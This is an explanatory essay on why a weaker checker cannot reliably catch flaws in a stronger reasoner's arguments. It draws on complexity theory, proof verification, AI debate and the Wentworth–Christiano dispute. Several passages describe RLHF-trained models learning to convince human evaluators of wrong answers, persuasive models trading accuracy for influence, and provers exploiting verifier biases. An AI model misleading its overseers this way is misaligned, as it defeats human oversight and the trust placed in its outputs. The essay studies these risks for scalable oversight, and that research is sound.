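# Why a weaker reasoner cannot reliably find the flaws in a stronger reasoner's arguments

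## What it takes to check an argument from a stronger source

Checking an argument means deciding, from its premises and steps, whether it gives good reason to accept its conclusion. People often check arguments from others who know more than they do, as patients do with doctors, jurors with expert witnesses and, increasingly, users with AI systems. A reader may follow such an argument from beginning to end and find nothing wrong with it, even though its conclusion is false.

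Suppose a lay reader receives a historian's fifty-page argument that the Early Bronze Age worked quite differently from the standard account. The reader thinks the conclusion is false, but the sources look in order, each chapter seems to follow from the one before, and after a weekend of checking the reader cannot name an error. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) describes much the same position and a blunt response to it, which is to say that the argument makes complete sense and still refuse to change one's mind. Philosophers have mostly approached such cases by asking how to assess the person making the argument. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how laypersons should evaluate experts' testimony and choose between rival experts. The reader also needs to know how strongly a careful search that finds no error suggests that the argument is sound.

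The prover is the party that produces an argument, honestly or not, and the checker is the party that must decide whether to accept it. An argument is correct if its premises are true and every step follows.

### Producing, detecting and locating

Producing the historian's case meant finding and arranging evidence. Detecting a flaw in it means knowing that some premise or step is wrong, and locating the flaw means identifying which one.

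A reader can know that an argument contains an error without knowing where it is. Casting out nines, an old test for multiplication, replaces each number by the sum of its digits and repeats this until one digit is left. For 23 × 47, the factors reduce to 5 and 2, whose product, 10, reduces to 1. The right answer, 1,081, also reduces to 1. A pupil who wrote 1,091 would get 2 and know the answer was wrong, but not whether the mistake was in the multiplying, the carrying or the adding. (The test misses some errors: 1,801 also reduces to 1.) A lay reader who has strong independent evidence against the conclusion of a fifty-page argument may be in the same position, with good reason to think there is a flaw but no indication of which page it is on.

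Researchers test language models on locating errors as a separate task. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), the model is told that its final answer is wrong and must identify the step where its reasoning first failed. That step may come well before the error becomes apparent, since reasoning based on a misread question can look fine for several lines. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that the models of that time generally struggled to find logical mistakes, even in unambiguous cases, but could correct them once told where they were. According to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models had trouble finding the first error in a student's work even when given a correct solution, partly because the steps in the two solutions did not correspond. In one case, the student took six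 steps by a different method, while the reference solution took three.

Models have improved, but searching for an error still seems harder than confirming one. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave research-level proofs to gpt-oss-120b, which they chose because it is relatively weak. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the model scored 0.68 at telling valid proofs from invalid ones. It scored 0.90 at deciding whether one specific proposed error was real and fatal. The two scores cover different sets of cases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that checking is much easier when a critic can point to the right sentence.

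Finding a flaw in an argument defeats the argument, but its conclusion may still be true. Nie and colleagues used frontier models to find nontrivial mistakes in each of eleven mathematical preprints from OpenAI. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

### What makes a source stronger

A stronger source can have several kinds of advantage, and they call for different remedies. The simplest advantage is time. A historian may have spent ten years on a case that the reader has studied for a weekend, and a patient reader can make up some of the difference by studying it longer. An advantage in knowledge, such as knowledge gained from an archive, shrinks if the reader can consult the same records.

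An advantage in computation is harder to make up for. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do. Only a player of roughly equal strength can directly judge the quality of a move it proposes. The paper also notes that an amateur can easily tell who won a finished game but may be unable to say which moves were mistakes.

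Barnes and Christiano point out in *Debate update*, a report on experiments with human debaters, that an expert's concepts can make an argument compact, and that the same argument becomes far longer without them. The expert may also trust those concepts from long experience, without being able to derive them from simpler principles. A version that a layperson can follow line by line may then have little to do with why the expert believes the conclusion.

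The aims of the source matter as well as its strength. An honest source makes mistakes where the subject is difficult, regardless of the reader's weaknesses. An optimizer searches for arguments that the reader will accept, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a reader catches nine out of ten flawed arguments of some kind. A historian who writes one flawed argument by mistake has a 10% chance of getting it past that reader. An optimizer that drafts twenty flawed arguments, and can predict the reader's reaction to each, has about an 88% chance of finding at least one that the same reader will accept (1 − 0.9²⁰, if the reader's chances of catching them are independent), and it presents only that one.

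A model can learn to persuade people of wrong answers without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that human raters approve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge model outputs. RLHF made the models better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and by 18.3% on a programming task. The time limit probably affected the size of these increases, though most readers also have limited time.

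Experiments on deliberate training for persuasion support the same conclusion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 participants and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The more persuasive a model was, the less accurate its information tended to be, according to the University of Oxford's summary, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). The most persuasive models filled their answers with more checkable claims than a reader is likely to check during a conversation. The experiments measured persuasion on political issues, where people often don't agree on whether a conclusion is true, so they are better evidence about the accuracy of premises than about the validity of proofs.

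### Finding flaws without a guarantee

A weak checker often finds the flaws in a strong prover's argument, but it lacks a guarantee that its rate of accepting false claims will stay below some limit whatever arguments the prover chooses. This matters most when the prover optimizes against that particular checker, because the checker's record on ordinary arguments then no longer shows how well it will judge the arguments it receives.

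Models check ordinary arguments fairly well. Nie and colleagues built a procedure in which a model proposes possible errors section by section, then examines each one separately. They set it to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. Under that limit, and without a reference solution, gpt-oss-120b rejected 70.4% of invalid solutions to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition and 58.0% of invalid research-level proofs. The Putnam figure is inflated because the researchers tuned the rejection threshold on the same problems they reported results for, and because the invalid solutions were frontier models' failed attempts, not chosen for their ability to fool this checker.

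In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) instructed a prover model to defend wrong answers. A second model, acting as verifier, rejected most of these defences, but they argue that average performance can hide systematic failures. Models that act as judges tend to favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them, and a prover could exploit any of these biases. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on the use of AI agents in economic theory, states, "A verifier that fails to break a claim does not certify it". If the proposer and verifier share a mistaken lemma, the verifier will miss the mistake every time.

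### Four ideas from computing and probability

Theorists call a computation efficient if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Comparing every pair of names on a guest list to find duplicates is efficient, since doubling the list roughly quadruples the work. Trying every seating order is inefficient, because ten guests have about 3.6 million orders and twenty have more than two quintillion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* recounts that Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that such difficulty is intrinsic to the function being computed. A faster reader therefore gains less than one might hope. Of the two best-known classes of problems, Irving and colleagues informally describe P as those whose answers are easy to compute and NP as those whose answers are easy to check. Most theorists believe that NP is the larger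 class, but nobody has proved it.

A machine-checkable proof is a list of lines, each either a premise or a consequence of earlier lines under a stated rule. Consider a faulty proof that 2 = 1. Let a and b be equal and nonzero. Then a² = ab. Subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b², or (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling a − b leaves a + b = b, so 2b = b, and 2 = 1. The error is the cancellation, which divides by a − b, or zero. A hurried reader may miss it, but a program that requires proof that the divisor is nonzero will reject the step. Interactive theorem provers such as Lean work this way. Asterisk's *Automating Math* explains that the mathematician writes the proof as code and, in essence, clicks a "verify" button. The mathematician's cleverness is then no threat to the check, because the program only has to check one small inference at a time.

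Nie and colleagues note that formalizing research proofs still takes a lot of work, and Zhang and colleagues note that the formal theorem may not match the informal claim it was meant to capture. The historian's fifty pages rest on judgements about evidence that no one has reduced to rules.

A protocol is a fixed set of rules for exchanging messages and reaching a verdict. It is complete if a prover telling the truth can get the truth accepted, and sound if a prover defending a falsehood succeeds only with small probability, whatever strategy it uses. Zhang and colleagues illustrate both properties with a conference organizer whose AI system claims that a schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, draws one at random, and checks it against the original records. A schedule with no conflicts passes every check if the system cites the right records,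 so the protocol is complete. If at least one in ten requirements fails, each draw finds a failure with probability at least 0.1, and the schedule passes 29 independent draws less than 5% of the time. The system can't improve those odds by arguing more persuasively, because the draws are random and the records are fixed.

If only one requirement out of a hundred fails, the organizer would need about 300 random draws for the same assurance, and would do better to read the whole list. Zhang and colleagues show that each additional check guards against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to fail if the organizer misreads a record. The checker must also know enough to carry out the checks. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model questioned another, and the strong results on difficult science questions came in chemistry and physics, where the questioning model had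 enough knowledge to sustain its challenges.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis, and equals the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In the Putnam test, about 95% of valid solutions and about 30% of invalid ones passed, so a pass was roughly 3.2 times as probable for a valid solution. If only one incoming solution in ten is valid, a pass raises the odds that a solution is valid from 1:9 to about 3.2:9, so it is still more likely to be wrong than right. Alexander's refusal to update is based on the limiting case, where false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, so the ratio is one and convincingness is no evidence. An optimizer pushes the ratio towards one by raising the pass rate of flawed arguments, so the strength of the evidence from a failed search for errors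 depends on who wrote the argument.

### Debate

Researchers have studied the problem most closely through debate, in which two capable parties argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human decides who won. The game is zero-sum. In their example, one agent recommends Alaska for a vacation and the other Bali. Bali sounds better until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to think of the passport problem, only to rule on it once the opponent raises it. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie",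 and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question. They also warn that a debater much stronger than its opponent may be able to lie irrefutably, and they suggest using the same model on both sides. Barnes and Christiano later found that even when debaters are equally strong, a dishonest one can often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) lists debate among the main approaches to scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks beyond a human judge's abilities, along with prover-estimator debate, a newer variant that addresses such arguments.

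## When finding a flaw is as hard as finding the answer

Debate relies on an opponent finding the flaw in a false argument and a weaker judge recognizing it. People hope both will happen because checking an answer usually takes less work than producing one. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation–verification gap. It is very wide for some tasks and absent for others, depending on what the checker has to establish.

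### Answers that are easy to check

Suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Ann, Ben and Cara. At least one of Ann and Ben must come. If Ann comes, Cara must come too. Ben and Cara refuse to attend together, and Ben will come only if Ann does. With A, B and C standing for the three invitations, the conditions form a logical formula:

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C) and (not B or A)

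The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes such a formula true. If a friend suggests inviting Ann and Cara but not Ben, the host can confirm that this works with four checks. Without a suggestion, the host has eight possible lists to try. Each additional guest doubles that number, so a hundred guests give about 10³⁰ lists, but checking any one list still means reading each condition once.

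This property defines NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if it has an efficient checking procedure such that the answer is yes exactly when some certificate, no longer than a fixed power of the question's length, passes the check. Here the certificate is the guest list. SAT is just as general when every condition joins exactly three variables or their negations, a version called 3-SAT. Any problem in NP translates efficiently into 3-SAT, so an efficient method for 3-SAT would solve every problem in NP efficiently. One such problem is whether a theorem has a formal proof of at most a given length. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that if P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long.

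Mathematics supplied a striking example in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take several complex numbers as input and compute the same number of outputs by polynomial formulas. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map is reversible near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is a nonzero constant, the map is reversible as a whole. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) presents a map in three variables, which mathematicians found with the AI model Fable, that breaks the conjecture. With u = 1 + xy, it is

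F(x, y, z) = (u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0), because most of the terms vanish. The input (1, −3/2, 13/2) makes u equal to −1/2, so the first output is −13/16 + 9/16, which is also −1/4, and the other two outputs are zero. Two different inputs give the same output, so the output doesn't determine the input. Confirming that the determinant equals −2 everywhere takes a longer but routine calculation. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated 20 July, the day of the announcement, reports a check of the map with the proof assistant Isabelle.

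Tao thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find the map, because more than a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to cancel for a map of this degree, and each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

### A flaw is also something to find

The Jacobian conjecture, a claim about every map of a certain kind, was refuted in July 2026. The refutation fits in a few lines and is easy to verify, but that did not help mathematicians who had not yet found it. Similarly, a flaw in an argument may be obvious once somebody points to it, but a checker still has to find it.

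Showing that no solution exists can be harder still. Suppose the host adds a fifth condition, that Ann will come only if Ben does. Now none of the eight lists works. In a case this small, the reason is easy to explain. If Ann comes, Ben and Cara must both come too, but they refuse to attend together. If Ann stays away, Ben has to come, but he won't come without her. With hundreds of guests and conditions, a working list would still be a short proof that a solution exists, but nobody knows of a kind of proof that is always short when there is no solution.

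coNP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a no answer has an easily checked certificate. "Are these conditions impossible to satisfy?" is in coNP, since one solution that satisfies them shows that the answer is no. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, observes that certifying a yes would require proving that no solution exists, and adds, "I have no idea how to prove that." Most theorists expect NP and coNP to differ, but this too is unproven. If P equalled NP, NP and coNP would be the same class, because an efficient method that always answers correctly can confirm a no as well as a yes.

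When a flaw is easy to recognize, "this argument contains a flaw" is an NP claim and "this argument contains no flaw" is a coNP claim. Plans work the same way. A hospital rule might set the dose of a drug from a hundred yes-or-no facts about the patient. The claim that the rule never produces an overdose covers about 10³⁰ combinations of facts. A nurse who is given one bad combination can work through the rule and confirm the overdose. Without being given one, a computer testing a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. Random draws protected the conference organizer against a schedule with many failures, but they would almost certainly miss an overdose that occurs in only a handful of combinations.

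Some claims of this kind have short confirmations. If the last line of the rule caps every dose at a safe maximum, that line is enough to confirm that the rule is safe for every combination. But nobody can guarantee that every safe rule has a short confirmation. The claim "This plan has no bad consequence" is even harder to confirm, because it covers situations that nobody has listed and outcomes that people may not agree are bad.

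For computer programs, part of the difficulty has been proved as a theorem. Suppose a company wants to know whether a program will ever order a transfer out of its bank account. The program searches through all polynomial maps with whole-number coefficients and all pairs of points with fractional coordinates, in order of size, and orders the transfer if it finds a combination that disproves the Jacobian conjecture. In June 2026, an auditor would have had to settle a famous open problem to say whether this program was harmless. It is harmful, because the conjecture is false and the search must eventually reach a counterexample, though perhaps not within the lifetime of any computer.

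Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of what programs do (as opposed to how their code is written) that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The proof for the bank transfer relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually stops when it runs on w. Given any M and w, one can write a new program that simulates M on w and orders the transfer if and only if the simulation stops. A perfect test for transfers would therefore also decide whether M stops on w, so no such test can exist.

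The theorem does not prevent an auditor from checking particular programs. For example, an auditor can clear a program that contains no instruction capable of ordering a transfer. But the theorem rules out a method that works on every program, which a checker would need if the prover chose the program.

### Complete proofs and ordinary arguments

A fully written-out formal proof is easy to check, even if it establishes a claim about infinitely many cases, because its author has already done the searching. A proof of a thousand lines has a thousand places where an error could be, so a checker can examine every line and, in detecting an error, also locate it.

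A computer can check a proof that nobody understands. *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* (Rousseau, October 2026) presents a result about factoring whose statement takes 13 lines in Lean and whose proof takes about 35,000. No human-readable explanation of the proof existed when it appeared. A reader has to understand the 13 lines to be sure that they state the intended theorem, but can leave the proof to the computer.

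Three features of ordinary arguments bring the problem back: compressed steps, universal claims and more text than anyone can read. In a compressed step, the writer asserts that one statement follows from others but leaves out the derivation. To check the step, the reader has to find the derivation, which is the same kind of search as producing the argument. If the missing part is 20 lines long and each line has ten plausible moves, there are 10²⁰ sequences to consider. A reader who does not find the derivation cannot tell whether the step is false or merely difficult.

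Published mathematics contains many such steps. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow describes spending many hours as a student on a handwritten manuscript until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition, he had none to offer. He gave up on fully understanding some later landmark proofs, and others required him to accept results from fields he did not know. In those cases he relied on the authors and on other readers who he hoped had read the papers.

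A universal claim can appear in an argument as one unremarkable sentence. The historian with the fifty-page case, for example, may write that no other account fits the evidence. The reader can confirm that every cited source exists and contains what the historian attributes to it, but still cannot confirm this claim, because a source the historian never cited may contradict it.

Rousseau mentions that one of Anthropic's formal proofs from the same week runs to about 152,000 lines. A person who spent ten seconds on each line would need more than ten working weeks to check it. Computers can check formal proofs, but the reader of a historical or political argument of that length has to check a sample or take much of it on trust.

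### The dispute between Wentworth and Christiano

AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano have disagreed for years about how much these difficulties matter in practice. Their question is whether people can safely delegate to AI systems work that they could not do themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people could not verify the most important proposals from an advanced AI. Christiano's reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls this probably wrong and clearly overconfident, since experience in research and development suggests that "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* treats their disagreement over this claim as the root of their different expectations about AI. If checking is generally easy, Wentworth writes, then delegation is viable in some deep and general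 sense.

Wentworth thinks people expect checking an answer to be easier than finding one because they look at the wrong sample of problems. When they think about P and NP, they consider problems that theorists selected because the answers are easy to check. Everyday experience has a similar bias, because people tend to outsource tasks whose results they can judge. As a counterexample, Wentworth notes that anybody can write a program that halts, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. The checker has to handle every possible input, including one an adversary picks. On this view, reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing it only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every mistake. People rarely come across flaws they cannot verify, but this does not reassure Wentworth, because they would fail to notice those flaws.

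Christiano answers that a buyer does not have to judge arbitrary products. A buyer who wants a program that halts can ask for one that obviously halts and reject anything unclear. Software security is harder, because a defender has to check the whole program for a hole that an attacker could hide anywhere. But a critic who finds a hole can usually demonstrate it by carrying out the attack, so people could use AI systems to search for flaws in the work of other AI systems. Christiano also looked at entries from a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out. He would see the problem differently if a flaw took great expertise or hundreds of hours to recognize even after a critic had identified it.

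One weakness of the halting example is that it compares finding one convenient program with judging all programs. If both parties face the same yes-or-no question and the checker may use any valid method, checking is never harder than answering, because the checker can always work out the answer from scratch. But a weak checker cannot do that. Wentworth's case therefore depends on someone else choosing the object and on the checker being unable to work out the answer alone, and both are true when a stronger prover selects an argument.

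Christiano is right about work where the buyer can set the form of the product, reject what is unclear, and tolerate an occasional missed flaw. Much engineering is like this, and so is a mathematical counterexample that anyone can recompute. Wentworth is right about work where one missed flaw would do great harm and the buyer needs assurance that none exists, such as a policy with effects over decades or a large program facing determined attackers. This is especially true when every useful proposal contains steps the buyer can't follow, because rejecting everything unclear would then mean accepting nothing.

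Between these cases, much depends on whether a capable critic can find the flaw and show it to the judge. The experiment by Nie and colleagues supports Christiano's view that a critic can show the judge a flaw, since a weak model judged specific proposed errors much better than it judged whole proofs. The experiment is less reassuring about whether the critic can find the flaw in the first place. Christiano's own work with Barnes produced arguments, some built on the difficulty of factoring, in which an equally capable opponent could not find the error either.

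### Hardness that nobody has proved

Rice's theorem holds unconditionally, but most other statements about how hard it is to find a flaw depend on an unproved assumption that some other problem has no fast algorithm. If that assumption is true, the search for the flaw has no fast algorithm either. The best-known assumption of this kind is P ≠ NP.

Bill Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, published notes from about two years earlier on the grounds for such beliefs. Gasarch gave two reasons to think that P and NP differ. The first was that many people had looked for a fast algorithm for SAT without success. The second, which Gasarch found more compelling, was that such an algorithm would also solve every other problem in NP. Three narrower assumptions lacked the second kind of support, and all three were disproved in October 2026. One was that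 no algorithm can decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero in time substantially below n². An internal Anthropic model lowered the exponent to 1.9992.

A hardness assumption is itself a universal claim, because it covers every possible algorithm. Researchers accepted these three largely because capable people had searched for counterexamples and found none. A stronger searcher then found counterexamples to all three within weeks.

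The conjecture with the widest consequences was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm replaces cn in the exponent with a quantity proportional to n log log n / √(log n). As n grows, that quantity eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, so no constant c can work. The ratio to n falls very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the constant factor left out, it is still about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. Both results are backed by Lean proofs.

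Any result that used ETH to show that some search for flaws takes exponential time has lost its support. Such a result may still be true, as Fortnow points out, but it needs a new argument. The new algorithms also count a formula's solutions, and a count of zero confirms that there are none. The improvement therefore applies to showing that no flaw exists as much as to showing that one does, provided the question can be written as a 3-SAT formula without adding too many variables.

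That proviso excludes many problems, including the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities). The algorithm gives nothing new there because translating the problem into 3-SAT produces far too many variables. The algorithm also doesn't resolve P versus NP, since even the improved running time grows much faster than any fixed power of n. Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with the weaker assumption that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2 to the power nᶜ steps. This assumption is compatible with the new results.

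The algorithm has no practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. Fortnow expects that the method will never beat the SAT solvers that engineers already use, which handle many large formulas quickly by exploiting their structure. Their success is consistent with hardness results, which describe the worst case. A flaw in an honest author's plan may likewise be easy to find, but an optimizer has an incentive to look for plans on which the solvers fail.

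### Whether factoring is still hard

Factoring a whole number means finding the primes that multiply together to give it. RSA encryption depends on factoring being hard, and so do some arguments whose errors even their own authors cannot find. In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had found a fast factoring method. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) traced it to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had written that OpenAI and Anthropic held unpublished results relevant to breaking codes. On 30 November, Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) identified the Anthropic result as a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, not for factoring. Several newer encryption systems, which cryptographers had designed to resist quantum computers, are based on these lattice problems.

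Other reports from the same period also describe no breakthrough. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that in September the engineer Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors, and factored a 270-digit challenge number in ten days with about 30 processor-years of work. Common RSA keys use 617-digit numbers. Rousseau's theorem, which adapts the counting method behind the refutation of ETH, does improve the best proven bound for factoring without randomness. For a number n bits long, the earlier bound was roughly 2 to the power n/5, and Rousseau's is below 2 to the power n/k for every fixed k, once n is large enough. The number field sieve, the method used to set factoring records, is already faster in practice.

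At the start of December 2026, nobody had published an efficient way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, and researchers still treated the problem as hard. (Shor's algorithm would do it efficiently on a large quantum computer, which nobody has built.) But the evidence is thinner than for SAT. Recht explains that factoring belongs to both NP and coNP. To show that a number has a prime factor below some limit, one can present the factor. To show that it has none, one can present the complete list of its prime factors, which anyone can check by multiplying them together and testing that each is prime. Problems with short certificates for both answers have tended to turn out easy, and Recht knows of only three that still lack efficient algorithms. Researchers therefore believe factoring is hard mainly because many able people have failed to find a fast method, which was also the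 main reason to believe ETH.

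## How errors survive in long proofs

A long proof can be hard to check even if it spells out every step. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, and each step independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The chance that every step is right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Among such proofs that contain errors, nearly nine in ten would have only one or two. If exactly one step is wrong, a reader who checks 30 steps at random has a 3% chance of coming across it, and would need to check 950 for a 95% chance.

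Reading every step is better, but a reader can still accept a wrong step. Suppose a reader notices a wrong step half the time. If this reader reads the whole proof and finds no errors, the chance that the proof is right rises from 37% to about 61%. If a second reader of the same ability also finds none, and the two readers' oversights are independent, the chance rises to about 78%. If the second reader overlooks exactly the same steps as the first, the chance stays at 61%.

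The error rate here is invented. Real errors tend to cluster in the difficult steps, which helps a reader who can tell which steps those are. An author who has misunderstood a definition will also repeat the mistake wherever the proof uses it.

### Arguments that survive a broken step

A mathematical proof is a conjunctive argument, so if any one step fails, the proof no longer guarantees its conclusion. *Proofs* (2023) quotes an ideal from the mathematician Nathanson in which each line follows simply from earlier lines or from theorems already proved, so the conclusions are true "unconditionally and eternally".

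A robust argument fails only if many of its parts fail. Suppose the historian with the fifty-page case claims that two Bronze Age towns traded with each other, and cites ten finds of foreign pottery, each with a 30% chance of being misidentified. If any three genuine finds would establish the trade, there is about a 99.8% chance that the evidence is sufficient. If the argument instead needs all ten to be genuine, because each one dates a different stage of a single route, the chance is under 3%. These figures assume that the misidentifications are independent. If one laboratory identified all ten finds by the same faulty method, the robust argument could fail as easily as the one that needs every find to be genuine.

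Each added step in a chain of inferences is another place where the argument can fail, whereas added pieces of separate evidence can make its conclusion more secure. The reader of a long argument therefore needs to know how much of the conclusion would remain if a given step were wrong.

### Hume's doubt about long demonstrations

David Hume raised a more general version of the worry in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), in a section on scepticism about reason. Hume wrote that the rules of mathematics are certain but people make mistakes in applying them, so confidence in a proof should depend on how reliable such reasoning has been in the past. He observed that merchants build safeguards into their bookkeeping rather than simply trust a long sum. A mathematician's confidence in a new proof grows with each rereading, and grows further when friends and then other scholars approve it.

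Hume then applied the same doubt to a person's estimate of their own reliability. That estimate is also fallible, so it needs a correction, and the correction needs another. He argued that each correction takes away a little confidence, until none remains.

The usual reply is that doubt about an estimate need not lower it. Someone who thinks a proof is 90% likely to be right may be too cautious or too confident. If the correct figure is equally likely to be 85% or 95%, the overall probability is still 90%. Even an endless series of reductions need not bring the probability down to zero. For example, multiplying it by 3/4, then 8/9, then 15/16 and so on, with each factor equal to 1 − 1/n², brings it ever closer to half its starting value.

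The reply does not refute Hume's original observation. A reader's confidence in a long proof depends not only on the rules of logic but also on who has checked the proof and how well such checks work.

### How errors in famous proofs came to light

In 1879 the London barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years. Kempe took a country out of the map, coloured the rest, and then put the country back. The hard case was a country whose five neighbours already used all four colours. Kempe freed a colour by swapping pairs of colours along two chains of countries. Either swap is safe on its own, but in 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which making both gives two neighbouring countries the same colour.

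Heawood's map showed exactly which step of Kempe's proof failed. It did not refute the theorem, because the map can be coloured with four colours. Heawood also used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are always enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

Mathematicians had evidence that a theorem by Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, was false long before anyone could find the error in its proof. He and Mikhail Kapranov published the theorem in 1989, as he describes in *Univalent Foundations* (2014). It connected ∞-groupoids, which are algebraic objects, with homotopy types, which come from the study of shapes. In October 1998, Carlos Simpson released a paper with a counterexample, which implied that the theorem could not be true.

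Simpson could not say where the mistake in the 1989 paper was, so, as Voevodsky recalls, it was unclear whether the theorem's proof or the counterexample was wrong. He and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. According to Nautilus, Voevodsky went through the details for years without much progress. He remained sure that the theorem was right until the autumn of 2013.

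The two papers contradicted each other, so at least one had to be wrong. Suppose an outsider in 1998 gave the long proof a 30% chance of containing a fatal error and the counterexample a 5% chance. If those chances are independent, the contradiction alone raises the probability that the proof was flawed to about 90% (0.3 ÷ 0.335). An outsider who gave each paper a 10% chance of error would reach only 53% and have little reason to side with either. Neither calculation requires finding the faulty line. Other researchers stopped using the theorem, much as this reasoning suggests, but nobody came forward to challenge its authors, whose reputations were strong by then.

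Another of Voevodsky's errors lasted for years because nobody suspected it. He wrote a paper on motivic cohomology, a branch of algebraic geometry, in 1992–93, and several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and built on it. In 1999–2000 he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma was false and could not be repaired. He proved a weaker, more complicated lemma that was enough for every application, and the corrected argument appeared in 2006. The original proof failed because it depended on every step being correct, but the results built on it still held because they could be proved another way. The eleven OpenAI preprints in which Nie and colleagues found mistakes had a similar outcome.

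Voevodsky thought the delay was so long because mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and resembles arguments they know to be correct. He also recalls an example of how much a short passage can hide. Andrei Suslin found a mistake in a lemma in an influential 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch soon after it was published. The repair, made public in 1993, replaced one paragraph with 30 pages of complex argument.

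In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which dates from 1611 and says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way greengrocers stack oranges. The proof, completed with help from Samuel Ferguson, consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After several years, they could point to no particular error and reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but they could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published it in 2005. By then Hales had started a project to write a version that a computer could check line by line, and the team finished it in August 2014.

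### What reviewers catch

Somebody eventually found the error or settled the question in these cases, but the cases provide little evidence of how often readers miss errors in general. To measure that, researchers have to know how many errors a text contains, and the simplest way is to insert the errors deliberately.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two of the eight, and none found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed the number of weaknesses they noticed.

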